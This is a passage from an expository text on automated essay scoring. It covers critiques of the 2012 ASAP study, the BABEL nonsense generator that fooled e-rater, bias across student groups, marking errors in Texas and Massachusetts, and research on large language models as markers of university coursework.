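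| Laughter | 0.61 | 0.60–0.73 | +0.07 | 7 |

Engines beat the human raters in 36 of the 81 comparisons, tied in one and fell behind in 44. "Similar to human scores" is therefore a fair summary of the average, but the results differed sharply between sets of marks. Most engines beat the human figure on five sets, and none reached it on the other four.

In 2015 the research team of ACARA, Australia's curriculum and assessment authority, was considering machine marking for NAPLAN, the national school tests. Its report summarised the results even more loosely, saying that every engine had agreed with human markers more closely than the two human markers agreed with each other. Perelman (2017), in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, pointed out that this was plainly wrong. The weakest engine, MetaMetrics's Lexile Writing Analyser, had a lower QWK than the human raters on every set except the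 laughter stories, and it was one of the four engines ACARA had tried.

### Perelman's critique of the reference mark

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, had been attacking the study since 2013. The published version of the argument, *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), calls on Shermis and Hamner to consider retracting the study. The most important and most technical objection concerns how the study measured reliability. It compared the two human raters with each other, but compared the engines with the reference mark. The two columns of agreement figures above therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

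On sets 3 to 6, which supplied 55% of the essays, the reference mark was the higher of the two human marks. The published rules gave this method only for the memoir and airship sets, and Perelman inferred it for the other two from the training data. Suppose a memoir answer falls halfway between a 3 and a 4, so that each rater is equally likely to give either mark. The possible pairs are 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4, so the raters agree half the time. But the higher mark is a 4 in three of the four pairs, so an engine that always gives such an answer a 4 matches the reference mark 75% of the time. It would match either rater alone only 50% of the time, the same rate at which the raters match each other.

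The averages suggest that the engines learned to mark generously. On the memoir set, the two raters' marks averaged 2.31 and 2.35, while the reference marks averaged 2.51. The engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

The library essays allow a cleaner comparison because the reference mark was the first rater's mark, so the second rater and the engines had the same target. The second rater reached a QWK of 0.80 for content and style, and the best engine 0.74. For conventions (grammar, punctuation and spelling), the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. The library set is also the only one that asks for an ordinary argumentative essay and in which every mark comes from one person. These results are the study's strongest evidence that the engines were worse than a trained human.

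Perelman is less worried about the sets where the reference mark was a sum, because there the raters' average marks line up with the reference. But a sum helps the engines too. Each rater makes errors, and when the organisers add two marks together some of the errors cancel. An engine or a person will therefore agree better with the sum than with one rater. Imagine a third human rater whose marks correlate with each of the other two at r, the same as they correlate with each other. If all three spread their marks equally widely, then

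correlation with the sum = r × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

For the laughter stories, r was 0.61, so this imaginary third rater would correlate with the sum at 0.68. The same calculation for the other two sets gives results very close to what the engines achieved:

| Set | Correlation between two raters | Expected for a third rater | Median engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Patience | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
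| Laughter | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The engines' apparent lead on these three sets almost vanishes. This is bad for the claim that software was "more reliable" than people, which the foundation and the university both made about some of the results. It is rather good for the more modest claim that a typical engine ranked these essays about as consistently as one more trained rater would have. (The figure for the laughter stories is rougher, since a third person settled some of the reference marks.)

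The mismatch can also hurt the engines, and here Perelman's case goes too far. The critique reports that the two human raters gave identical marks to 64% of the computer letters, while no engine achieved more than 47% exact agreement. But each rater chose from six marks, while the engine had to predict the sum of the two raters' marks, which had eleven possible values. When one rater gave a 3 and the other a 4, the engine had to predict exactly 7, so an exact match was harder to achieve. The same problem affects exact agreement on the patience stories, as well as ordinary kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. Perelman's low figures for the engines on those measures are mostly not evidence of bad marking.

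A fairer test would compare each engine with each rater separately, then compare those results with the agreement between the raters. Perelman calls this the standard method and cites a 2010 study by McCurry in which the human raters clearly outperformed the software by this measure.

### Paragraphs, reading tests and essay length

Perelman also objected to the texts themselves. A double-spaced page holds about 250 words, so most of the sets consisted of single paragraphs. The organisers had also stripped the paragraph breaks from even the longer essays, so an engine could not assess whether the student had organised the essay into sensible paragraphs.

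Jaison Morgan, one of the project's managers, defended the sample in an email to Perelman. He said the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays and had also tried other countries. Some pieces were shorter than the team wanted, but the states that supplied them called them essays. That explains why the sample included short pieces, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. A result on 100-word answers is useful to a state that sets 100-word answers, but it doesn't show how an engine would handle a 2,000-word history essay at a university. The missing paragraph breaks probably made the engines look worse, if anything, because the raters who gave the original marks presumably saw the breaks.

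A related complaint is that sets 3 to 6 didn't test writing at all. Their rubrics reward understanding of a passage, and the materials for the memoir and airship sets describe them as reading tests. The scoring notes for the airship question list the facts a student should mention, such as the violent winds at the top of the building, the flammable gas and the laws against low-flying airships. Although Perelman's only programming class was in 1967, he was fairly confident he could write a program that did well on this question by counting key words and their synonyms.

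Agreement with a reading mark can't show that an engine judges writing, but that doesn't mean the reading questions were easy for the engines. Although Perelman later described sets 3 to 6 as the ones where machines performed best, all nine engines had lower QWK than the human raters on the cyclist and hibiscus questions, even with the generous reference mark. Those two questions ask students to interpret a text. The engines did better on the airship question, perhaps because a list of facts is easier to match than an interpretation.

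The last major objection is that the engines did well largely because longer essays in these sets had higher marks, as Perelman argued in a 2014 article, *When "the state of the art" is counting words*. In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) found an average correlation of 0.70 between length and mark in the released essays, nearly as high as the correlation between the two human raters on the patience stories.

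Jeon and Strube then tested how much a neural network could gain from length. Networks like Taghipour and Ng's divide their totals by the number of words in the essay, so that an essay doesn't produce larger numbers just because it is longer. Jeon and Strube instead divided by the average length of all the essays on that question, so longer essays produced larger numbers and the network could use the difference.

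This small change raised the average QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, slightly higher than the 0.764 of much more elaborate networks. On the laughter stories, QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. The researchers also tried the change on essays from TOEFL, the English test for foreign students, where length and marks correlate less strongly (0.59). It made no real difference there, and it did not help on the ASAP essays when they used XLNet, a large network already trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

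So Perelman was right that length explained much of the agreement on these essays, at least for simpler programs. The marks could still mean something, because a 14-year-old who can write 400 words in an exam usually has more to say, and more practice in saying it, than one who stops at 80. The human raters also gave longer essays higher marks, but we can't tell from the ASAP figures whether they were rewarding length or content. An engine can get a high QWK without distinguishing between the two.

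### Shermis's reply and the missing statistics

In 2013 Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that most of the objections were mistaken, and that his side was at least doing research while the critics had done little of their own. The second point may be fair, but it doesn't answer any of the objections.

Shermis conceded Perelman's complaint that the study made its comparisons without testing for statistical significance. With nine engines, nine sets of marks and five measures of agreement, there were 405 results, and some engines would look good by luck. Shermis said he had not run a regression analysis because the vendors, including McGraw-Hill and Pearson, had let him test their software only on the condition that he not do so. The original paper did not mention this condition. He added that anyone who knew what they were doing could analyse his work further.

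The lack of statistical tests matters mainly for the close results. With 600 essays, a correlation of about 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the median engine's lead of 0.02 on the airship answers could easily be luck. Its deficit of 0.10 on the library essays is very unlikely to be luck, particularly since all nine engines fell short. The vendors' condition looks worse than its statistical effect would suggest, because companies with products to sell had restricted the analysis, and states that might buy those products could not have learned this from the paper.

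The research team eventually met some of Perelman's demands. It released the raw test marks for seven of the nine engines, but two vendors refused. In 2014 Shermis published a new version in a peer-reviewed journal. Perelman, who sits on that journal's editorial board, describes this version's support for automated scoring as more qualified and notes that it ends with a fairly long list of limitations. In a separate article that year, Shermis disputed that the choice of reference mark mattered much.

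On the sets that used sums, the choice of reference mark was enough to make engines that roughly equalled human raters appear to beat them. The exact size of the effect is harder to work out for sets 3 to 6, but its direction is clear. Shermis's claim is easier to defend if it is only that the engines were in the same range as human raters, because most would stay in that range whichever reference mark was used. Randy Bennett, a senior researcher at ETS, and his co-author Mo Zhang examined the same results and reached a view closer to Perelman's. Their conclusion carries more weight than the same one from a long-standing opponent of automated scoring, because ETS sells e-rater and had an engine in the study.

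Smarter Balanced had meanwhile lowered its expectations for automated scoring, and by 2013 it planned to have people mark 40% of the writing section. "The technology hasn't moved ahead as fast as we thought," said Jacqueline King, one of its directors.

### A benchmark for later research

Researchers kept using the ASAP essays long after the contest ended. Before it, they had rarely been able to compare scoring programs, because testing companies kept their essays private. ASAP let anyone download thousands of marked essays, and the collection became the standard benchmark for automated essay scoring. Kaggle never released the marks for its final test essays, so most researchers divide the training essays into five parts, train a program on some parts and test it on the rest.

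Progress on this benchmark was slow after neural networks arrived. In Jeon and Strube's comparison, more complicated networks from 2017 and 2018 both reached an average QWK of 0.764, barely above Taghipour and Ng's 0.761. In 2018, Cozma and colleagues reached 0.785 without a neural scorer, by combining comparisons of the character strings in different essays with information about word meanings. Jeon and Strube's best system reached 0.786 in 2021. It used XLNet and measured how closely the words in a new essay resembled those in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays, an idea close to e-rater's vocabulary features.

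All these scores are below the 0.814 of the 2012 winners. The contestants could train on all the released essays and faced a different test set, so the lower scores don't show that software got worse over the next nine years. But it has improved less since 2012 than a reader of any single paper might think. A gain of 0.003 on old essays with imperfect human marks may not reflect any improvement in marking.

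The benchmark is also limited because most of its essays come with only an overall mark, so researchers can't use them to check whether a program scores argument separately from grammar. A program can rank highly by matching the overall marks for the wrong reasons.

A chatbot may have been trained on the ASAP essays and their human marks before a researcher asks it to mark them. The essays and marks have been online in the same file since 2012, and the companies that build language models collect huge amounts of text from the web. If the chatbot has memorised some of the marks, the test will overstate how well it can mark new work. Even if it hasn't, it may have learned how raters used these particular scales. Outsiders usually can't check, because most companies don't publish their training data. A researcher can avoid the problem by using new essays that have never been online, marked by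 people to the same rubrics. If the chatbot agrees with the raters noticeably less on those, its score on the old essays overstated its ability.

The Learning Agency Lab ran a successor on Kaggle in 2024, Automated Essay Scoring 2.0, with a larger collection of essays. New essays help only until they also spread across the web. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, already has a copy of the contest data, so future language models may well train on these essays too.

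### What the prize could show about unaided writing

The most defensible reading of the 2012 results is that, on some tasks, an engine trained on several hundred or more marked answers to a question could rank new answers to that question roughly as an extra human rater would. It did worse on argumentative essays and on questions about literature. This was already useful to a state that wanted a second score for short exam answers.

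The results could not show whether the human marks were good. Bennett and Zhang point out that two raters may agree because both use the same shortcut, such as glancing at an essay's length. An engine that copies such raters perfectly will copy the shortcut too. Bennett and Zhang looked for research on how raters mark essays in American state tests and found no programme that had published a substantial body of it.

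The 2012 study used essays that teenagers had written for state exams, ten years before ChatGPT. Writing a long, well-punctuated answer took some effort and skill, so the number of commas was a usable clue to a student's ability. The study did not test the scoring engines on essays like Dana's, in which a chatbot supplied the commas.

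## What scoring engines reward besides good writing

A scoring engine can agree well with human raters while rewarding the wrong features, as long as those features usually accompany good writing. Length is the best-known example. Students who write well in a timed exam tend to write more, so an engine that adds marks for length will mostly add them to the right essays. But it will score concise, well-written essays too low and padded ones too high.

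### Essay length

Longer essays tended to get higher marks in the 2012 prize data. To find out how much of an engine's agreement with a human rater comes from length, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation. This is roughly the correlation that would remain among essays of the same length:

partial correlation = (r − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between two sets of marks, and a and b are the correlations of each set with length.

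A scoring engine can look as good as a second human rater in the usual test, yet be worse at telling apart essays of equal length. In an invented example, two human raters' marks correlate at 0.75 with each other and at 0.70 with length. An engine's marks also correlate at 0.75 with a human rater's, but at 0.90 with length. Among essays of the same length, the two humans' marks still correlate at 0.51, while the engine's marks correlate with a human's at only 0.39.

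Without a direct measure of length, Jeon and Strube's simple network agreed only slightly less with the human marks on the real prize essays, except on the laughter stories, where agreement fell a lot. These results may understate the role of length, because students who write more also write differently, and a network can detect those differences.

Researchers at ETS accept that length affects automated scores. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, attribute this to the fact that people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. Critics point to short pieces of great prose. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recounts that Mark Shermis, who ran the 2012 vendor study, put the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines and it got only 2s and 3s. This is a weak test because Lincoln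 wasn't answering an exam question.

### Experts who tried to fool e-rater

ETS looked for weaknesses in its own engine, e-rater, early on. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001; journal version, Powers and colleagues, 2002), researchers challenged specialists in writing, computational linguistics and related fields to write essays that they thought e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. The researchers then compared e-rater's marks with those human raters gave the same essays.

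The writers found it easier to get a mark that was too high than one that was too low. Some succeeded by repeating paragraphs over and over. Others varied their sentence structure, used sophisticated vocabulary and added phrases that signal the steps of an argument. Teachers recommend all three, so an engine can't just penalise them.

The researchers concluded that e-rater might mark inaccurately if a high-stakes exam used it alone. Powers and colleagues report that the study led ETS to add flags for essays like those in the study to later versions. The challenge is good evidence that e-rater had loopholes, but not of how many candidates used them, since its writers were experts who had set out to win.

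A later ETS experiment tested a tactic an ordinary candidate could use, memorising impressive words. Software replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of the essays kept the same mark. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a well-coached student could insert more.

### The BABEL generator

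To run a more extreme test, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote a program in 2014 called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user types one to three words, and BABEL produces a meaningless essay full of rare words and smooth transitions. The team based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had described for e-rater, and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week.

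BABEL's essays got high marks from all four engines the team could try. The team could not try Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. In 2012 a New York Times reporter had asked Pearson to give Perelman access, but a vice president refused because Perelman wanted to show why the engine didn't work.

To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's practice website for the GRE. He collected marks for 38 nonsense essays, and all got between 4 and 6 on the six-point scale. Sixteen got a 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman had made the longer essays by randomly interleaving paragraphs from two BABEL essays on the same keywords, which would have destroyed the structure of a real argument. *BABEL Generator* also records an essay that got a 0, with a warning that it was too long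 to score accurately.

This is strong evidence that e-rater could give a meaningless essay top marks. But such an essay would not necessarily earn a 6 on the GRE itself. As ETS described the exam in 2020, a trained rater and e-rater both mark each essay, and the candidate gets the average if the marks closely agree. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks. If the first rater gave a BABEL essay a 1 and e-rater gave it a 6, e-rater's mark would not count.

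### ETS's filter for nonsense

Cahill and colleagues repeated Perelman's experiment with more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave many of them a 3. The researchers wrote that these marks were still much higher than the essays deserved. On a task where candidates compare two sources, the marks did not change.

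They then trained a separate program to recognise BABEL essays from e-rater's own measurements. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that were not in its training data, just over half of them from BABEL.

The task was easy because BABEL's essays were excessive in every way. They used such rare words that their values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of real essays. E-rater adds up weighted features, so it cannot treat an implausibly high value as a bad sign.

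The researchers also ran the filter on 434,656 essays from real exams to see whether it would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. The paper's abstract gives 76, which counts only one of the five exam tasks. Human raters had given 89 of the 90 either a 1 or no valid mark, and the other a 2. In a high-stakes exam, flagged essays go to another person.

Perelman called the filter "a solution in search of a problem", because no candidate could run BABEL in an exam hall. He worried instead that test-preparation companies could teach students BABEL's techniques, such as padding and memorised long words. Cahill and colleagues concede that an essay with a little nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to catch than a BABEL essay, but they doubt that it would fool e-rater as effectively.

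I think most readers would side with Perelman on what the filter fixes, because it removes the embarrassing example but leaves the scoring formula unchanged. Cahill and colleagues did try a more general approach, which measures how closely the words in an essay relate in meaning. On opinion essays from an English test, real candidates' essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL's averaged 0.093, with very little overlap. On the comparison task, the averages were 0.103 and 0.093, and many real essays looked as disjointed as BABEL's nonsense.

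### Differences between groups of students

An engine can match human raters on average while overmarking one group of students and undermarking another. ETS scales e-rater's marks to have the same average as a human rater's, so if e-rater overmarks one group, it must undermark the rest on average. For example, if 10% of candidates gain 0.6 of a mark each, the other 90% lose about 0.07 each.

In a 2012 study that Perelman quotes, ETS's own researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human and e-rater marks on the GRE by country and ethnicity and found large differences. On the issue essay, which asks candidates to argue for a position, e-rater marked candidates from mainland China over half a point higher than human raters did, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. That is four times the limit of 0.15 that a 2012 guideline sets for the gap between average engine and human marks, which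 Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) cite in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*.

The ETS researchers suggested that Chinese coaching schools, which teach students to memorise long passages, might partly explain the gap. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic and mark it down, but e-rater would give it a high mark for its clean grammar and tidy structure. Perelman suggests another cause. E-rater's classroom version finds only about 40% of errors in the use of "a" and "the", which native Mandarin speakers may make often. Both explanations are plausible, and the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

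African American candidates got lower marks from e-rater than from human raters. Perelman suspects that this is because e-rater is good at finding verb forms that differ from standard English. In a separate study, scores from the classroom version of e-rater predicted course grades accurately for every group except African American students, which makes it less convincing to argue that the human raters were too lenient.

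The human rater on the GRE limits this problem but doesn't remove it. If e-rater scores an essay half a point too high and the human scores it correctly, the two scores are close enough that the GRE averages them, and the candidate still gains a quarter of a point.

More recent studies measure such differences in several ways. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) describes a test that squares the difference between the engine's mark and the human's on each essay, then uses a regression to estimate how much of the variation in these squares depends on the student's group. Squaring hides the direction of an error, so an engine that gives one group half a mark too much and another group half a mark too little would pass. Researchers therefore also compare the differences without squaring them. Plasencia-Calaña found that both trained engines and a chatbot struggled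 with bias and with essays at the ends of the scale.

All these tests treat the human mark as correct, so they would miss any prejudice that the engine had learned from the raters.

### Zero scores in Texas

At least one person marks each GRE essay, but in some American state tests an engine alone now marks most essays. Texas redesigned its school tests, called STAAR, in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers as before. The state says marking them all by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. It began using an engine in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the engine was trained on 3,000 answers that had already been through two rounds of human marking, and that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000.

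According to the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter to school districts, people still mark about 25% of the answers, partly to check the engine. The engine also sends them unusual answers, such as those in another language or with unfamiliar vocabulary, and for these the human mark counts.

The first results alarmed schools. The teachers' union Texas AFT reported that about eight in ten written answers on one high school English exam got a zero, up from about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the marking. Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told NBC DFW that 45 to 50% of the district's students were scoring zeros, depending on the grade.

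The state replied that many students who take the December exam are retaking it after falling short the first time, which makes the comparison with spring a poor one. It also told the Dallas Observer that a change of rubric, not the engine, explained the rise in zeros. Evidence from Houston supports that explanation. Texas Public Radio (2024) reported that about 54% of Houston's fourth graders got a zero for writing in 2023, before the engine came into use, up from about 5% in 2021. So the test could produce many zeros without the engine, though this doesn't show that the engine's own zeros were right.

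In March 2024 the agency offered to let districts view the answers that had scored zero, but would not take rescoring requests at these viewings. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a state service centre for schools, maintains that the zeros were correct because students had gone off topic or not answered the question. This claim would have been more convincing if people had re-marked a random sample of the zeros without knowing the first mark.

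### What rescoring in Texas can prove

Texas schools can also ask the state to have a person re-mark an answer. Requests on reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca (2026) in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, or about one for every five requests.

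The engine had originally given only 58% of the marks that went up, and people had given the other 42%. Since the engine gives roughly three quarters of all marks, human marks were more likely to be raised. But this isn't a fair comparison, because people mark the unusual answers that the engine passes to them.

The rescoring rules also push up the number of marks that rise. Schools choose which answers to contest, and a mark can rise or stay the same but never fall. Suppose a second rater would disagree with the first on 40% of essays, scoring half of those higher and half lower. Then 20% of the marks would rise, even if the first rater was just as good as the second. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued the state. The judge wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

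The third-grade results are much harder to explain. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas sent back 5,420 tests that year and 35% came back higher. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests it sent back, 85% came back higher, and in nearly 40% of cases the mark rose by at least four points out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests sent back for rescoring got higher marks. The state's general explanation is that writing is hard to mark consistently, but ordinary disagreement between careful markers shouldn't produce so many gaps of that size, so something probably went wrong with the third-grade marking.

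At one Dallas high school, seven students who had failed the English exam passed it with their new marks, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. A review costs $50 unless the mark rises. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money themselves.

The scoring engine did not cause another Texas correction in 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit after an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams. Reviewers had looked for answers that the original rules missed, such as "ferst" for "first". The answers were single words, numbers and short phrases, and the engine had marked none of them.

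### The Massachusetts error

The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard that a pilot of automated essay scoring had found very high agreement between an engine and expert human scorers. In grades 3 to 8, an engine now marks each essay first and people check 10% of the essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, an engine and a person both mark every essay.

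In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some marks didn't fit the essays. A district official looked at three of them and found that one was off by a point, another by two, and the third had got 0 out of 7 when the official thought it deserved a 6. The state then found wrong marks on about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state blamed a temporary technical issue and said it had resolved the problem by early August. Its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state said scores in random batches of other essays were also rechecked.

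The state said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts. That can't be right if all 1,400 essays came from those districts, because the average would be nearly ten essays per district.

Only about one essay in 500 had a wrong mark, so the usual agreement statistics would barely have changed. A random 10% check would have included about 140 of the wrongly marked essays among some 75,000, too few to affect an average much. To find the errors, someone would have had to look at individual essays where the two marks were far apart.

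Other states have people check more. In Ohio, people re-mark the first 500 answers and 25% of the total, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce. New Jersey's engine scored about 90% of essays alone in 2025, but for the new tests in spring 2026 the contractor assumed people would mark 25% of answers, as Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports. Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants people to reassess the writing of any student who fails a machine-scored section. That rule would probably have caught the zero in Lowell, but it would not catch an essay the engine marked too high.

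## General-purpose chatbots as markers

The Texas engine was trained on answers that people had already marked. A lecturer who pastes essays into a chatbot and asks for marks skips that step. The chatbot has been given none of the department's marked work, so its 65 may not reflect the same standard as the department's 65.

### Psychology coursework at three universities

Corsi and colleagues tested this on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. The students had agreed to the use of their work, and staff had already marked it as part of the degree. The assignments came from 50 modules and answered 87 tasks. British universities mark out of 100, with 70 or more earning a First and 60 to 69 an upper second.

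In March 2026 the researchers had three models mark every assignment without giving them any marked examples. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model, and the results in the table come from the other 608.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| QWK, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| QWK, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
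| QWK, GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| QWK, best average of the three | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Best single model's rank correlation with human marks | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Same degree class as the human mark, best single model | 62% | 57% | 37% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. A Manchester department that relied only on the Cambridge results would have picked the wrong model and got about half the agreement it expected.

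Manchester's marks are more spread out than Cambridge's, and the models were least accurate on very good and very bad work. But this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between the two universities (8.3 marks at Manchester and 5.2 at Cambridge). Even on assignments with similar human marks, the models were usually further off at Manchester. The cause could be the tasks, the students' writing or the human marking, and the study can't separate their effects.

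Newer models have since succeeded all three, so the exact figures are already somewhat dated.

### Agreement between human markers

Each assignment had a single agreed mark, so Corsi and colleagues couldn't measure how well their own human markers agreed. They use published figures instead, such as correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between markers on compulsory units in British psychology degrees. Correlations on optional units were lower, and some were not statistically significant. In a 1990 study by Laming, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and their marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.72.

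By this standard, GPT-5.4 at Cambridge did about as well as another examiner would. The best single models at Nottingham and Manchester fell just below the least consistent pairs of examiners. The comparison is rough because the human figures are from the 1990s and from different work.

Inconsistent human marks limit how closely any marker can agree with them. If two examiners' marks correlate at r and their errors are independent, even a perfect marker's marks would correlate with either examiner's at only √r. For r = 0.47, the bottom of Laming's range, this is 0.69. So even if Manchester's human marks were that unreliable, a better marker could still agree with them much more closely than these models did.

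### Compression towards the middle

Marks from all three models clustered around 61. The table shows how far, on average, they were from the human marks at each level.

| Human mark | Average error of machine marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

An essay that a human marked at 74 would typically get about 62 from the machine, a low upper second instead of a First. When the human marks for two assignments differed by ten, the machine marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average.

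Some of this would happen with any second marker, because a very high mark is partly good luck with the first marker and the next mark tends to be lower. But a second human who spread marks as widely as the first, and whose marks correlated with the first's at 0.6, would put those two assignments six marks apart. The models' marks also had only 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks, which luck in the human marking can't cause.

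A likely reason is that a marker who can't tell how good an essay is will make smaller errors on average by giving marks near the middle. The researchers may have encouraged this slightly by choosing the prompts with the smallest squared error, a measure that favours cautious marks. Their choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation, since others have found the same pattern without choosing prompts this way.

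In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) used one fixed prompt to have 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of American school essays. On the six-point scale, 97% of the models' marks were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that human raters had given a 6.

A model that marks too harshly is easy to correct. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 to every mark Claude gave, its QWK rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and its average error fell from 7.4 marks to 6.7. It is harder to correct a model whose marks are compressed into a narrower range than human marks. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6. Stretching raises high marks and lowers low ones, so it also enlarges the error when Claude has marked a weak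 essay high or a strong one low.

### Why averaging the models didn't help

If three models make independent errors, averaging their marks should cancel some of those errors, as averaging the marks of two human markers does. Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the models' marks. Their main method was no more accurate, within the margin of error, than the best single model at any of the universities.

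All three models were wrong in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% the researchers would expect if the errors were independent. If three models each give First-class work about 62, their average is also about 62. In a separate test, Rangel and Davalos found that the median mark from the three best open models agreed with human raters slightly less well than the best model alone (0.594 against 0.604).

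Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's. If a tired lecturer gives a good essay a 55 and three models each give it a 64, all three models will look too generous. Each assignment had only one human mark, so there is no way to tell how often this happened. The three models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester, where they agreed least with the human markers, so a lecturer can't treat a second chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation.

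### Changing the prompt

The researchers tested 27 prompts per model, combining three choices that a lecturer might make:

- The rubric: none, a short version with the grade boundaries, or the full text.
- Information about past marks: none, the usual distribution of grades, or that distribution with a warning against bunching marks in the middle.
- The method: give a mark directly, mark each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

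Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Telling the models how grades were usually distributed cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini but did not reduce it for GPT-5.4. Warning them against bunching their marks did not improve any model's accuracy and made Claude less accurate.

Including the full rubric in the prompt didn't help any of the models, even though the human markers were supposed to follow it. It increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. At Cambridge, however, Gemini's best prompt included the full rubric, although that finding comes from only 27 assignments and could easily be chance. No prompt was best for every model, or for any one model at every university.

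### Sentence complexity and other surface features

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary variety, sentence complexity and errors, to see which were related to its marks. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the models' combined marks correlated with 20. The features and the university together explained 11% of the variation in human marks and between 32% and 37% of the variation in each model's marks.

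Both people and models tended to give higher marks to assignments that were longer, denser or richer in vocabulary. Only the models tended to give higher marks to assignments with more complex sentences.

These figures overstate the contrast a little, because human marks contain more random variation, which no feature can explain. The difference was also much weaker at Nottingham, where the models' marks had the stronger correlation for only 14 of the 33 features. The study also can't show that complex sentences cause a model to give a higher mark, since students who write them may do other things that raise the mark. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the style.

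### Informal and non-native phrasing

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions, then rewrote each answer in three ways without changing the argument: with grammar and spelling mistakes, in casual language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models marked every version out of 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to deduct marks for grammar, style or informal language.

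The models deducted them anyway. The table shows the average loss compared with the original essay.

| Rewritten version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Llama penalised informal language very consistently, and the published effect size implies that most of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. The same changes had little or no effect on the scores for mathematics and programming answers. Essays have no equivalent of a correct equation, which a model can recognise whatever the wording around it.

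The experiment is small, and the essays were not written by students. Turning a formal argument into slang can also make it vaguer without the rewriter noticing, so part of the penalty may have been fair. No independent human raters marked the rewritten essays, so we don't know whether a teacher with the same instructions would have done better. Still, the ranking of the three penalties was the same for two models from different companies, and the instruction to ignore style did not eliminate the penalties.

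Such a penalty may be fair in an English test, but in a history course, a student who argues well in awkward English could get a lower grade than one whose argument is no better. Paul could avoid the penalty by having a chatbot smooth his prose.

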